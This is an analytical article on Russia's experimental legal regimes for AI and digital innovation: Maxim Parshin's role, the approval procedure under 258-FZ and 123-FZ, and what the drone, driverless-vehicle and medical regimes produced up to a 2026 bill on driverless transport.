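# Maxim Parshin and Russia's experimental legal regimes for artificial intelligence

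## Who Parshin is and how an experimental legal regime works

In Russia, an experimental legal regime is a temporary set of rules that lets named participants test a technology without following certain legal requirements. Two federal laws introduced these regimes in 2020. Federal Law 258-FZ, *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (2020) ("On Experimental Legal Regimes in the Sphere of Digital Innovation"), covers many technologies nationwide. Federal Law 123-FZ covers only artificial intelligence in Moscow. The first eight projects chosen for the national scheme included drone freight, self-driving cars, automated hotels and contactless medical examinations, according to *Russia introduces regulatory sandboxes for digital innovation*.

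Lawyers and officials often call the regimes regulatory sandboxes, the international name for supervised testing under relaxed rules. Debevoise's *Russia Adopts Law on Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) treats the two terms as equivalent, but Zemlyannikova's *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как механизм внедрения цифровых инноваций* (2025) distinguishes them. The distinction has some basis because, outside finance, every Russian regime needs its own government decree, while a sandbox in another country is often a standing scheme run by one regulator.

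### Parshin's post and its limits

Maxim Parshin was a deputy minister at the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry). He held the post by July 2020, when PLUSworld's *Maxim Parshin unveils measures to support Russia's IT industry* (2020) reported his speech to G20 digital ministers on tax cuts for Russian IT companies. He still held it in April 2023, when RUSSOFT's *Number of Russia's IT industry employees rises by 12% in 2022* (2023) reported his figures on IT jobs and pay. He also supervised the ministry's grants for IT development. This evidence suggests he mainly worked on state support for the software industry.

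Parshin left office between 13 July and 6 September 2023. On 13 July, Interfax's *Investigators asking court to arrest Deputy Digital Development Minister Parshin* (2023) still gave him his title. It reported that he faced a charge of taking a large-scale bribe, and that investigators wanted a Moscow court to hold him until 12 September. On 6 September, Interfax's *Russian Digital Ministry to change procedure for issuance of grants* (2023) called him the former deputy head. The ministry suspended new grants after his detention and began auditing earlier awards. In December, Interfax's *Former Yandex, Ozon manager Kuchushev appointed Russian Deputy Digital Development Minister* (2023) reported that Sergei Kuchushev would oversee policy for the IT industry.

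A different ministry, the Ministry of Economic Development, runs the regimes. It receives proposals, drafts the programmes and compiles the final assessments. It is easy to confuse with the Ministry of Digital Development because it also has a digital department. Interfax (2024) lists a "department of digital development and data economy" among those under its first deputy minister, Maxim Kolesnikov. The Ministry of Digital Development gives an opinion when a regime falls in its own policy field or affects its powers. It also sets the procedure by which participants destroy depersonalised data (personal data with identifying details removed). A deputy minister there could argue for regimes in public and help shape the ministry's opinions, but could not admit a company or approve a programme.

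### How an ordinary rule can block a test

Russian freight rules prescribe a consignment note with boxes for the driver's details and for the driver's signature on accepting the goods and again on handing them over. The officials who designed the form assumed there would be a driver, so the owner of a lorry with nobody on board cannot complete the paperwork for a load, however well the vehicle drives.

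258-FZ is meant for obstacles of this kind. The government may set up a regime only if four conditions hold together:

- Existing rules make the innovation impossible or substantially harder to introduce.
- The technology is usable, or needs technical or organisational preparation before use. (It is hard to imagine a proposal failing this one.)
- The regime should advance at least one of the aims that the law lists, among them competition, better services and improvement of the general rules themselves.
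- The proposal contains a reasoned assessment of the risks to people, property and the state, with measures to reduce them.

### The procedure, step by step

President Putin signed the law on 31 July 2020, and according to Debevoise it took effect on 28 January 2021. The details here follow the July 2021 edition, which lists eight fields: medicine, transport, agriculture, finance, distance selling, construction, public services and industry. The government can add others. In finance, the Bank of Russia makes the decisions that ministries and the government make in other fields.

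Participants in a regime cannot obtain exemptions for activity that carries a high risk to vital interests of the individual, society or the state, including the protection of state secrets and the security of critical information infrastructure. A regime also cannot serve as grounds for tax breaks, so the tax cuts that Parshin presented to the G20 in 2020 were a separate measure.

Companies, sole traders and public authorities may propose a regime, with local authorities confined to the field of public services. A company must not be in bankruptcy or have tax debts above a quarter of its assets, and its directors must have no criminal record. The law shuts out foreign companies, and also Russian ones in which companies from listed offshore jurisdictions hold half or more of the capital. The applicant describes the special rules it wants and the measures against harm, and attaches a draft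 programme, the document that will later fix every term of the test. Review then runs on a timetable:

1. The Ministry of Economic Development checks the applicant and the papers within 15 working days.
2. The ministry responsible for the field, a designated business association and, if the regime covers a single region, that region's government give opinions within 25 working days. The upper house of parliament receives the proposal for information.
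3. The Ministry of Economic Development writes its own opinion within another 15 working days.
4. The government considers the proposal within 30 working days, or a coordinating body takes it up if the opinions conflict.

That adds up to 85 working days, or seventeen weeks, when everyone agrees and nobody asks for changes. If the two ministries and the region all reject the proposal, it fails without reaching the government. If they disagree, the coordinating body tries to settle the disagreement and must refuse the proposal if it cannot. This gives one determined ministry a good deal of power. The business association must give an opinion, but its opposition alone does not send a proposal to the coordinating body.

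The government approves the regime and its programme by decree. The programme must list each provision that will not apply and the requirements that replace them. It also sets the territory, the participants, the safety measures, the supervising bodies, what counts as a breach and the indicators for judging success. A company that wants to join later applies to the ministry responsible for the field, which has 30 working days to refuse or to send the government a draft amendment to the decree. A programme can provide a faster procedure.

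A regime may initially last three years at most. Participants report on their results no later than 70 working days before the regime expires, or 25 if it runs for a year or less. The Ministry of Economic Development then has 30 working days to prepare a combined report with outside experts and a public discussion. The report must conclude that the special rules are fit to become general law, fit after changes, or not fit. If the conclusion is favourable, the government either decides to amend the general law or extends the regime by a year. If it decides to amend the law, the regime continues until the new rules take effect, again for no more than a year. In practice, a regime can therefore run for at most four years, not counting time lost to suspension.

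The ministry suspends a participant until it corrects its breaches, and can expel it for more than two breaches in a year or more than one gross breach. The government can suspend a whole regime for up to three months, for instance when a new federal law changes the regime's conditions or when the regime has had no participants or applicants for three months.

Most regimes should end when their term expires, but the law provides several ways to end one early. A new federal law can close a regime. The government can cancel one that has had no participants for six months, has created unforeseen risks that the participant cannot remove, or has led to violations of people's rights. A participant can also ask for a regime to end early if returning to ordinary rules would harm nobody else involved.

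Whoever causes harm during a test is still civilly liable and must pay for it, even if the participant acted lawfully under the programme. Amendments from 2024 added rules on harm caused by AI. Participants must also tell customers which rules differ from the ordinary ones, and a customer who goes ahead after that notice has legally agreed to the special rules. People who never deal with the company, such as pedestrians near a driverless car, get notices and a right to complain but cannot choose whether to accept those rules.

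### Why parliament had to amend other laws

When 258-FZ took effect, it could not yet lift the most important rules. A programme may change or switch off a provision of a federal law only where that law expressly allows it. The government can make exceptions to its own regulations, such as the freight rules and their consignment note, but it cannot override a federal law such as the Road Safety Act by decree.

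Parliament supplied the missing permissions in Federal Law 331-FZ, *О внесении изменений в отдельные законодательные акты Российской Федерации* (2021) ("On Amendments to Certain Legislative Acts"), dated 2 July 2021, five months after the main law took effect. It added a sentence to many articles of older statutes, allowing a regime's programme to change or exclude the article's requirement for participants. The amended statutes include the laws on road safety, motor insurance, vehicle inspection, taxis and road transport. The Air Code was also amended, so that a programme can, for example, change or exclude the duty to carry certain documents aboard an aircraft. In health care, the amendments allowed different ways of signing electronic consent and different rules for clinical trials of medical devices built with AI.

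So parliament decides in advance which requirements can be negotiated, and the government then negotiates them case by case. A company blocked by any other federal requirement has to wait for parliament to pass another law.

### The Sber Automotive proposal

*Об установлении экспериментального правового режима* ("On the Establishment of an Experimental Legal Regime"), written by the Ministry of Economic Development after July 2021, is an example of a proposal. It consists of a covering letter and a draft decree. Sber Automotive Technologies and other companies asked to carry passengers and freight in highly automated vehicles, the Russian legal term for vehicles that can drive themselves, with or without a person on board. The draft names four participants: Sber Automotive, a Gazprom Neft supply company, the electronics maker StarLine and a Yandex testing company. It covers about forty regions,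 including annexed Crimea, for three years. The ministry asked for opinions within ten working days, though the 2021 text of the law allowed twenty-five.

The draft divides vehicles by who is inside. Some carry a test driver in one of the front seats, who must be ready to take over. Others carry no test driver, and a remote operator chooses the route and watches the system's readings without steering. Most of the exemptions exist for the cars and lorries without a test driver:

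- The driver's details and signatures disappear from freight documents, and a reference to the programme takes their place.
- Participants need no trip sheets, the daily record that a Russian carrier keeps for each vehicle.
- Participants may carry paying passengers without a taxi permit.
- Inspectors do not check the added self-driving equipment at the periodic technical inspection if the vehicle has a certificate from an accredited laboratory.
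- Parts of the Road Safety Act and the motor insurance law do not apply.

In return, the companies accept duties that ordinary carriers do not have. They must insure each vehicle for at least 10 million roubles on top of the compulsory policy, fit it with tamper-proof recorders for sensor data and video, and mark it with a triangle containing the letter A. After a crash involving a vehicle without a test driver, a representative must reach the scene within an hour.

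Vehicles without a test driver enter each zone in stages. For at least 100 hours, a remote operator monitors each vehicle while an employee also watches it by eye. For another 100 hours, one remote operator monitors each vehicle alone. After that, one operator may handle several vehicles. A company moves to the next stage only if the system caused no crash by breaking traffic rules during the last 100 hours. Only one vehicle in the zone has to complete the sequence. A company needs two months of operating experience before it carries freight for others and six months before it carries passengers.

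If a crash kills someone or causes serious or moderate injury, the participant is suspended until an official or a court finds that it broke no traffic or operating rules. If the vehicle is found to have caused the crash by breaking traffic rules, the participant is expelled. This is stricter than the general law, which expels a company only after a second gross breach in a year.

The draft has weaknesses in its vehicle testing and its measures of success. The laboratory tests the vehicle against ordinary technical standards for wheeled vehicles, but it relies on the company's own signed declaration for the self-driving system, including whether the system obeys traffic rules and reacts safely to other people's mistakes. It examines only one vehicle in a batch of up to 150 identically modified ones. As a measure of success, the draft sets a minimum mileage that rises from 10,000 to 100,000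 over three years, but gives the unit as millions of kilometres, which must be a slip. Its rows for serious crashes and traffic offences contain only dashes, which could mean zero or that nobody had set a target.

The draft gives Parshin's ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development, no role in the regime, although it lists AI first among its technologies. It names the Ministry of Transport and the Ministry of Industry and Trade as the policy bodies, and leaves supervision to the Interior Ministry, the transport inspectorate and regional taxi inspectors.

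### The Moscow law

Federal Law 123-FZ, dated 24 April 2020, came first and is much narrower. It defines artificial intelligence as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Read literally, this excludes a system that does a job worse than a person. But the "set" is broad, and includes infrastructure, software and data-processing services as well as the model.

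A company or sole trader registered in Moscow that develops or uses AI can apply to the city's authorised body, and becomes a participant once that body enters it in a register. Individual tests do not need their own government decree. The city government sets the detailed conditions, including when owners of video surveillance systems hand over their images.

The Moscow regime mainly offers participants the right to process depersonalised personal data under agreements with the city's authorised body. They may not pass the data to anyone outside the regime. The Personal Data Act at first made this exception only for the Moscow law. 331-FZ extended it to the national regimes, both in the general article on processing and in the one on health and other sensitive data. Under 258-FZ, participants may not pass such data to anyone else and must destroy it when they leave the regime.

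As enacted, 123-FZ gave the Moscow experiment five years from 1 July 2020, which puts its end at 1 July 2025.

| | 258-FZ (July 2021 text) | 123-FZ (as enacted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Whole country; each programme sets its own area | Moscow |
| Subject | Digital innovation in eight listed fields, and others the government adds | Artificial intelligence |
| Who sets the special rules | The federal government, or the Bank of Russia in finance | The Moscow city government |
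| How a company enters | By proposing a regime or joining an existing one | By entry in the city's register |
| Main benefit | Exemption from named legal provisions | Access to depersonalised data |
| Term | Up to three years, plus one | Five years from 1 July 2020 |

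## Parshin's case for testing AI under temporary rules first

Few of Parshin's remarks from his years in office can be traced, and none of those is about experimental legal regimes. Other people made the reasonable argument for testing AI before legislating. Most of them worked at the Ministry of Economic Development, in the offices of deputy prime ministers or at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that also develops AI. Parshin's own ministry made a version of the argument in a 2021 paper, which a colleague signed. Parshin himself talked about internet governance, money for software companies, and the regulation of data and online platforms.

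### What Parshin said

PLUSworld's account of Parshin's G20 speech in July 2020 does not mention the regimes, although the speech would have been a natural place to raise them. His subject was the conditions that Russia was creating for digital technology. The ministers met online on 22–23 July, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed 258-FZ on 22 July, when the Moscow law had been in force for three weeks. In PLUSworld's account, he went from the tax cuts to consumer rights, the security of personal data and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. A short news report can leave things out, so this is weak evidence about his views, but it does not support the idea that he was promoting the regimes.

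He also spoke about industry support in September 2021, when he discussed grants with IT companies in Tatarstan (Tatarstan Ministry of Digital Development, *Deputy Minister of Digital Development of the Russian Federation Maksim Parshin holds…*, 2021). All his numerical claims, including the April 2023 figures in RUSSOFT, can be checked, but they concern taxes, jobs and pay. The table lists his dated remarks alongside the state of the regimes at the time.

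| Date and occasion | What he said | State of the regimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–23 July 2020, G20 digital ministers | Company income tax for IT firms would fall from 20% to 3%, and their insurance premium rate to 7.6% | Moscow experiment three weeks old; 258-FZ not yet signed |
| 7 April 2021, Russian Internet Governance Forum | A UN body, preferably the ITU, should make rules for the internet; no figures | 258-FZ in force, but parliament had not yet amended the other federal laws |
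| 24 September 2021, Tatarstan | Discussed grants for IT businesses | Amendments passed; drone regime in Tomsk still awaited |
| April 2023, statement on the IT industry | IT employment rose 12% in 2022 to 761,000; pay rose 19% and was twice that in other industries | Driverless vehicle regime about a year old |

Two of the dates in the last column come from reports on particular regimes. RIA Tomsk's *Drones can start delivering goods in the Tomsk region in October* (2021) reported that on 7 October 2021 Vladislav Fedulov, a deputy minister of economic development, was still saying the Tomsk regime might start that month. The non-profit organisation Digital Economy reported that the government approved the driverless vehicle regime on 17 March 2022.

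Two other remarks come closer to the subject, though neither mentions the regimes. At a discussion of data management, quoted by investinregions.ru, Parshin said that Russia had no structured document on the matter. He asked what data are in law, whether the state can limit a company's right to use them, and whether it can make private companies hand them over to the government. He called this "an open-ended question". Someone who thinks the basic concepts are unsettled has a reason to hold off from a general law. But his last question was about a possible new duty on companies, so the remark is not a plea for lighter rules. (The heading above it calls for "flexible regulations", but those are the site's words.)

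In his other remark, about online platforms, Parshin said that only the United States, China and Russia had both global and local platforms on their markets, and that Russian ones competed successfully with the global giants. Regulators therefore had to act "as carefully as possible" to avoid upsetting this balance, investinregions.ru quotes him as saying, while remembering to "take care of our own". He was arguing for restraint in order to protect domestic companies. The usual argument for experimental regimes is that nobody yet knows which rules a new technology needs, and a minister could accept either argument without the other.

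### The argument, and who made it

In its strongest form, the argument for experiment before legislation has four steps. None of them is traceable to Parshin.

1. **Technology changes faster than statutes.** Vladimir Gabrielyan of the internet company Mail.Ru Group said in April 2021 that laws on technology companies and platforms have often become irrelevant by the time they take effect. The Russian Internet Governance Forum's *Meeting Report 2021* (2021) records the remark.
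2. **A general law written early fixes mistakes in place.** Rustam Tikhonov, who ran the department for strategic development and innovation at the Ministry of Economic Development, supplied a reason in Kommersant (2021). The level of risk depends on the use, he said, and a driverless quarry truck differs greatly from a pilotless passenger aircraft. A single law written before anyone has measured those differences is likely to be too strict for the truck or too lax for the aircraft.
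3. **A limited test yields evidence.** Tikhonov said that the regimes let the state watch how a technology develops and so reach a balanced view of its risks and possibilities in practice. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko pointed out that an error in an AI system can affect a huge number of users because the system scales so easily. He was arguing for ethical standards, but the same fact is a reason to keep early tests small.
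4. **What works becomes permanent law.** 258-FZ itself provides for this step, through the final report on each regime.

Alexander Krainov, who directed AI development at Yandex, said that many mistakes happen today because people cannot use AI where it would reduce risk. If he is right, the case for testing first is stronger, because waiting for a complete law prolongs avoidable accidents and losses, while a small test could start reducing them sooner.

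The second step is the most open to dispute. Kristian Bartholin, of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, told a Moscow forum in 2021 that technology develops much faster than legislative practice. The Russian argument starts from the same premise, but Bartholin concluded that countries should agree on binding rules and avoid tying them to particular technical solutions. If lawmakers can write such rules, an early law need not lock in many mistakes. A supporter of the regimes could reply that an inspector cannot work out what to require of a quarry truck from a rule general enough to survive ten years of change. The disagreement is partly about what the law is for. Bartholin wanted to prevent violations of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lawmakers can write a duty not to discriminate without knowing how the next model works. The Russian regimes deal mostly with matters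 such as who signs a freight document, where the details of the technology matter more.

The authorities meant to remove legal barriers over time, and the regimes were one means of doing so. The officials who ran them did not offer them as a substitute for legislation. Soon after the government adopted its 2020 concept for regulating AI and robotics, Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, told TASS that her colleagues were drawing up a schedule of legal acts for the development of AI. Tikhonov was speaking publicly about AI regulation by December 2020, when ICT.Moscow (2020) interviewed him alongside Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank. The argument is much easier to connect with Tikhonov and Neznamov than with Parshin.

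### His ministry's paper for the ITU

The Russian Ministry of Digital Development's *Prototyping regulatory patterns for the digital world in the Russian Federation* (2021) is the closest thing to an official case from Parshin's side of the government. The ministry submitted its two pages on the Moscow law and 258-FZ in response to an ITU circular of 23 March 2021 requesting contributions on good regulatory practice. Maria Kazanskaya, head of the ministry's department of international cooperation, signed the covering letter. Parshin's name is not on the document, though he may have agreed with all of it.

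The paper links faster lawmaking to the COVID-19 pandemic and names Kaspersky Lab, Yandex, the telecoms company MTS and members of the Skolkovo technology hub as participants in the Moscow experiment. When the ministry wrote it, the experiment was less than a year old, so its claims are forecasts. Four are definite enough to check:

- Yandex would be able to develop a driverless vehicle service that should greatly improve Moscow's transport.
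- MTS would be able to provide telemedicine in which a doctor can make a diagnosis without a face-to-face consultation.
- The conditions of the experiment would prevent the use of personal data from intruding on people's private lives.
- Companies could bring a technology to market after a successful test under 258-FZ.

The Yandex forecast was doubtful from the start, because depersonalised data can help to train a driving system, but access to it does not remove the legal requirement for a driver. An exemption from that requirement came only with the national scheme and the decree of March 2022. The MTS forecast has a similar problem, since access to health data does not by itself change the rules on how a doctor may make a diagnosis.

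The last forecast also differs from the fourth step of the general argument. A company wants to sell its product after the test, but the public justification for exempting it is that the test will improve the rules for everyone, including competitors that never took part. If the government kept extending or replacing temporary permissions, the company could sell its product without any improvement in the general rules.

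### Soft law for AI, legal rules for the internet

Chernyshenko, not Parshin, is on record as pairing the regimes with soft law, meaning voluntary codes that carry no legal penalty. In a November 2021 interview with Kommersant, he described 258-FZ and its companion amendments as a way to remove administrative barriers, and said the new AI ethics code would complement such legislation. He argued that soft rules reduce the risk of error where the state cannot yet introduce strict ones. He ruled out making the code compulsory, at least until the government saw direct risks of ethical breaches. Under this approach, the regimes loosen particular laws for particular companies, while everyone who signs the code agrees to behave ethically in the meantime.

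Large Russian companies signed the code in late October 2021, and 25 organisations had joined by November. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Sberbank and Yandex, drafted it with the government's Analytical Centre. Under the code, people remain responsible for an AI system's effects, and companies should match precautions to risk and tell users when they are dealing with a machine if their rights are at stake. Signatories had two months to appoint an ethics officer or set up a commission. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of MTS, expected wide adoption to turn the code into business custom, which is a source of law in Russia. Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft called signing it an advertising campaign "in a good sense" and thought compulsion would ruin it.

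Parshin took a different position on the internet. On 7 April 2021, at the Russian Internet Governance Forum, he called for a worldwide consensus leading to a global pact. According to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *World consensus essential for internet governance* (2021), he wanted a body within the UN to develop and implement "legal regulations and standards on internet governance", and thought the ITU was the most suitable. Later that day, speakers at a session on AI and ethics discussed ethical principles as a foundation for soft law. The forum does not list Parshin among that session's participants.

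The two approaches can be reconciled. Computers in every country have to use compatible addresses and protocols, which requires international coordination, whereas a driverless lorry on a Russian road mostly concerns Russia. Russia also had a diplomatic interest, because Parshin was proposing to give more power to the ITU, an agency it hoped to lead. Its candidate for secretary-general, Rashid Ismailov, spoke in the same session as Parshin. Still, anyone who accepts that technology changes faster than legislation should be uneasy about a global pact, which is slower to negotiate than a national statute and harder to amend. Gabrielyan made that point about internet platforms at the same forum, one day after Parshin spoke.

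### The position in 2025 and after

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave the clearest official statement against early regulation in February 2025, well after Parshin had left office. According to the news site www1.ru, he said it was not the time to start regulating the development and use of AI. Premature restrictions could slow the technology down, so Russia would introduce no AI legislation for two years and would study other countries' experience in the meantime. The government also wanted to avoid acting too late.

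Grigorenko's proposal to learn by watching other countries partly overlaps with the argument for the regimes. Watching costs little and puts no Russian pedestrian at risk. A regime puts people at risk during the test, but it produces evidence about Russian roads, hospitals and courts that foreign experience cannot fully supply.

Two academic articles defend the Russian approach. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, compare international and Russian experience and favour soft law combined with experimental regimes. All three work at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university that signed the ethics code in 2021. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, examine how Russia already regulates AI. Neznamov had told the internet forum in 2021 that self-regulation and ethical principles were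 "the most reasonable approach".

The second article's three authors all work at Sberbank, which helped draft the ethics code and whose affiliate Sber Automotive applied for exemptions for driverless vehicles. They know the system first-hand, and their employer gains if it continues. Their article is a useful account of the rules and of what a large developer wants from them, but it is not independent evidence that the approach works.

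The government acted sooner than Grigorenko's statement suggested. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026), by February 2026 his office was drafting a framework law on AI with restrictions in areas such as health care, education, the courts and public safety, but no new requirements for business for the time being. Parshin's former ministry published the bill on 18 March, as the law firm KKMP noted, thirteen months into the two years.

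## What the regimes for drones, driverless vehicles and medical AI produced

Maxim Kolesnikov, the first deputy minister of economic development, told a committee of the upper house of parliament in July 2026 that Russia had run 19 experimental legal regimes in 2025, one of which had finished. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Комитет Совфеда рассмотрел доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026), the regimes let more than 250 companies and sole traders test technologies. More than 250,000 people took part, for instance by riding in a driverless taxi or using telemedicine. This figure does not show whether the rides were safe or whether patients' health improved.

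Vladimir Voloshin, who ran the ministry's digital economy department, gave one of the earlier counts at a transport forum, according to *In Innopolis, for the first time, drone delivery will be tested* (2023), from Tatarstan's Ministry of Economy. *Adaptation of Experimental Legal Regulation* (Yefremov, 2025) took another from the official register. The September 2024 count comes from *Ministry of Economy Implements New Norms for Experimental Legal Regimes*, an article on the news site www1.ru.

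| Date | Regimes | Breakdown | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | 1 | Driverless vehicles | Digital Economy |
| December 2023 | 12 | 6 for drones; 95 companies, of which 56 in drones and 28 in medicine | Tatarstan's Ministry of Economy |
| September 2024 | 16 | 13 for unmanned aircraft (doubtful) | www1.ru |
| 27 June 2025 | 18 | None given; companies and others had filed 239 proposals | Yefremov |
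| 2025 as a whole | 19 | Medicine, public services, driverless ground vehicles, unmanned aircraft | Parlamentskaya Gazeta |

The total of 16 regimes for September 2024 fits the series, but the figure of 13 for unmanned aircraft does not. Nine months earlier, Voloshin had counted six drone regimes, which left six others. Kolesnikov described a medical regime as the first to finish, and it was still running in 2025. So unless the government had cancelled some of the six non-drone regimes early, they were all still in force in September 2024, and at most ten of the 16 could have been for drones. The most likely explanation is that the 13 covers all unmanned vehicles, including cars and lorries.

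The 2025 figures also don't quite match. *Experimental Legal Regime* (Kovalenko, 2025) lists two new regimes from October and November 2025, which would bring the register's total from 18 to 20 rather than 19. One of them may have replaced an older regime. Kovalenko also notes that the Bank of Russia had not yet used its power to create regimes in finance.

### Drones

Before the regimes, a drone operator needed permission for each flight, which was close to prohibitive for a regular delivery service. Taiga, a federal project to set up drone deliveries in the Tomsk region, had been under way since 2018, and RIA Tomsk reported in October 2021 that the legislation had hindered it.

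The planned Tomsk regime was to last three years and start with 13 participants. Russian Post wanted to make weekly cargo deliveries on experimental routes, and a Gazprom Neft supply company expected large savings on deliveries to oil companies. Routes had to avoid large settlements, airfield control areas, restricted zones and places where crowds gather. Owners had to insure against injury and damage to third parties. Vladislav Fedulov, the deputy minister who presented the plan, hoped it would become Russia's first regime, but the one for Yandex's driverless cars came first, five months later.

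Bashkortostan's programme, which the government approved in April 2023, covered more kinds of work. Digital Economy listed cargo delivery, aerial photography, crop spraying and fighting forest fires, with seven companies taking part for three years. Five other regions already had regimes that allowed cargo flights. The economic case for cargo flights was that remote settlements depend on seasonal routes or on crewed aircraft that are too expensive for small loads. A national regime for agricultural drones followed in September 2023, and one for air logistics in November.

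These programmes tested rather little artificial intelligence. In Bashkortostan a pilot on the ground marks the main points of the route on a screen and sets the flight parameters. The plan then goes to the drone's autopilot and to air traffic services. The pilot must stay in direct control throughout the flight, as the Tomsk draft also required. The two regimes could show whether drone freight is profitable and whether drones can share airspace with other aircraft, but they could show little about how to regulate a machine that makes its own decisions.

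The plan for Innopolis, a technology town in Tatarstan, was more ambitious. Voloshin said in December 2023 that flights there could begin in early 2024, under the first programme to allow drones within a city. The company behind the proposal wanted one operator to control a "swarm" of drones that would follow programmed routes automatically, while its software platform managed the traffic. With one person watching several aircraft, the software would have to do much of the work that a pilot did in Bashkortostan, so Innopolis would be a better test of automation.

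Voloshin's drone figures (six regimes, 21 regions, 56 companies) show how many companies had permission and where. They do not include flights, tonnes of cargo or hectares sprayed, so a company that flew once counts the same as one that flew every day. At the end of 2025, Kovalenko wrote that there was no complete information on the progress and results of Russia's regimes.

The best evidence of how drone freight turned out is a new government experiment. In November 2026 Kommersant reported that Deputy Prime Minister Andrei Nikitin had announced trials of drone logistics in eight regions, chosen from 18 regional applications. They include Yakutia, Sakhalin, Tatarstan and two oil and gas districts in western Siberia. The drones are to carry food, post, documents and medicines, especially to places far from the main routes. The trials are meant to build on the earlier experiments and produce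 an economically efficient model that other regions can copy. More than four years after the first regimes, the authorities were therefore still looking for a form of drone delivery that covers its costs. That is a legitimate result for an experiment, but a less encouraging one than the oil companies expected in Tomsk.

By the end of 2025, no drone regime had led to permanent rules through the procedure in 258-FZ, because the only regime to have finished was a medical one.

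### Driverless cars and lorries

The first regime of any kind was for Yandex's driverless cars. Digital Economy's account of the March 2022 programme sets out where a person had to stay on board:

- On the streets of Moscow, in Innopolis and in Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea coast, the car could run with a test driver, who sat in the front passenger seat.
- In Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation centre, it could also run with no test driver, and a remote operator could connect if the car needed help.

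Yandex planned to start a taxi service between three metro stations in Yasenevo, a district in the south-west of Moscow. Passengers would order a car in the company's ordinary app and pay the ordinary fare. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, but Yandex still had to pay an employee to ride in the car. A trial on those terms can show how the car handles traffic, but not whether a driverless taxi is cheaper than an ordinary one.

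At the launch, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that driverless cars could become an organic part of the urban infrastructure by 2025 if the tests went well. Dmitry Ter-Stepanov of Digital Economy, which gives the business opinion on each proposal, said then that live testing would help change the general rules in three years, by March 2025. The government sent a bill to parliament on 13 November 2026, twenty months after that date, and the notes to the bill describe the vehicles as still being tested in experimental regimes.

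A separate proposal covered freight on the M-11, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. In March 2022 a consortium that included seven members of a transport industry association was preparing a driverless corridor there, and the association's director expected Yandex's approval to speed up the next approvals. Moscow 24's *"Автодор" планирует продлить маршрут беспилотных грузовиков до Тюмени* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the state road company Avtodor planned to extend the driverless lorry route to Tyumen, in western Siberia. In September Moscow 24 reported plans to run driverless lorries across the bridge between Blagoveshchensk and the Chinese city of Heihe.

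In August, CNews' *Беспилотные тягачи снижают издержки перевозчиков на 15–20% на плечах свыше 700 км* (2026) claimed that driverless lorries cut carriers' costs by 15–20% on hauls of more than 700 kilometres, and that their rate of at-fault incidents is approaching zero. The M-11 between Moscow and St Petersburg is slightly shorter than 700 kilometres. If the saving appears only on longer hauls, that route is a marginal case, which may be one reason for wanting to reach Tyumen.

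The safety claim is harder to use. An incident rate is hard to interpret without the number of lorries, the distance they covered and the rate for human drivers on the same road. A motorway is also an easy place to drive, with no pedestrians, crossroads or oncoming traffic in the same carriageway. Counting only the incidents that were the lorry's fault leaves out some that matter, such as a car hitting the back of a lorry that braked for no good reason. Participants should have the data if their programmes kept the recorders and mileage targets of the Sber Automotive draft. Publishing crashes per million kilometres would settle much of the argument.

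Meanwhile the tests were reaching the time limits set by 258-FZ. A regime that began in spring 2022 could last until about spring 2026 at most. On 13 November 2025 the government set up a new regime for highly automated vehicles, which Kovalenko lists among the current ones. If it has the usual three-year term, it will last until permanent rules take effect.

### The bill on driverless vehicles

The November 2026 bill is the most substantial piece of permanent law to come out of the regimes so far, although parliament has not yet passed it. Its explanatory note, quoted in the Moskva news agency's *В Госдуму внесен законопроект о регулировании работы беспилотного транспорта* (2026), says the bill would permanently regulate driverless vehicles on public roads, outside the experimental regimes. The rules would take effect on 1 September 2027.

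RAPSI's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о беспилотном транспорте* (2026) describes the three levels of automation the bill covers. At level three the car drives itself, but a driver must take over when prompted. At level four it needs no driver under set conditions, and at level five it can handle any road situation. Cars at levels four and five may drive themselves only while connected to a remote support service.

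Several of these ideas resemble the conditions that officials drafted for the tests in 2021:

| | Draft programme for Sber Automotive and others (2021) | Bill (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote operator | Chooses the route and watches the readings, without steering | Watches the vehicle and can take control |
| Recorder | Tamper-proof, for sensor data and video | A "black box" that records continuously |
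| Insurance | At least 10 million roubles on top of the compulsory policy | The compulsory policy, with a higher price set by a Bank of Russia multiplier |
| After a crash | A representative reaches the scene within an hour | The operator tells the traffic police, and calls the emergency services if anyone is hurt |

The resemblance suggests that the drafters used the regimes as a model. It is weaker evidence that they learned from the results, because they could have copied the recorder and the remote operator from the 2021 paperwork without looking at any test data. The change in the operator's role, from watching to being able to take control, looks more like a lesson from experience. But it could equally reflect the wishes of the security services, since the bill obliges operators to stop or restrict a vehicle when the Interior Ministry, the Federal Security Service (FSB) or certain other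 agencies demand it.

Other provisions have little to do with road tests. Data on the vehicles' operation must stay in Russia. Only authorised workshops may service the vehicles, except for tyre fitting and refuelling, and foreign shareholders may own at most half of such a workshop. Foreign manufacturers need a representative in Russia who provides a bank guarantee. The government could have made these decisions about industrial policy and security in 2020.

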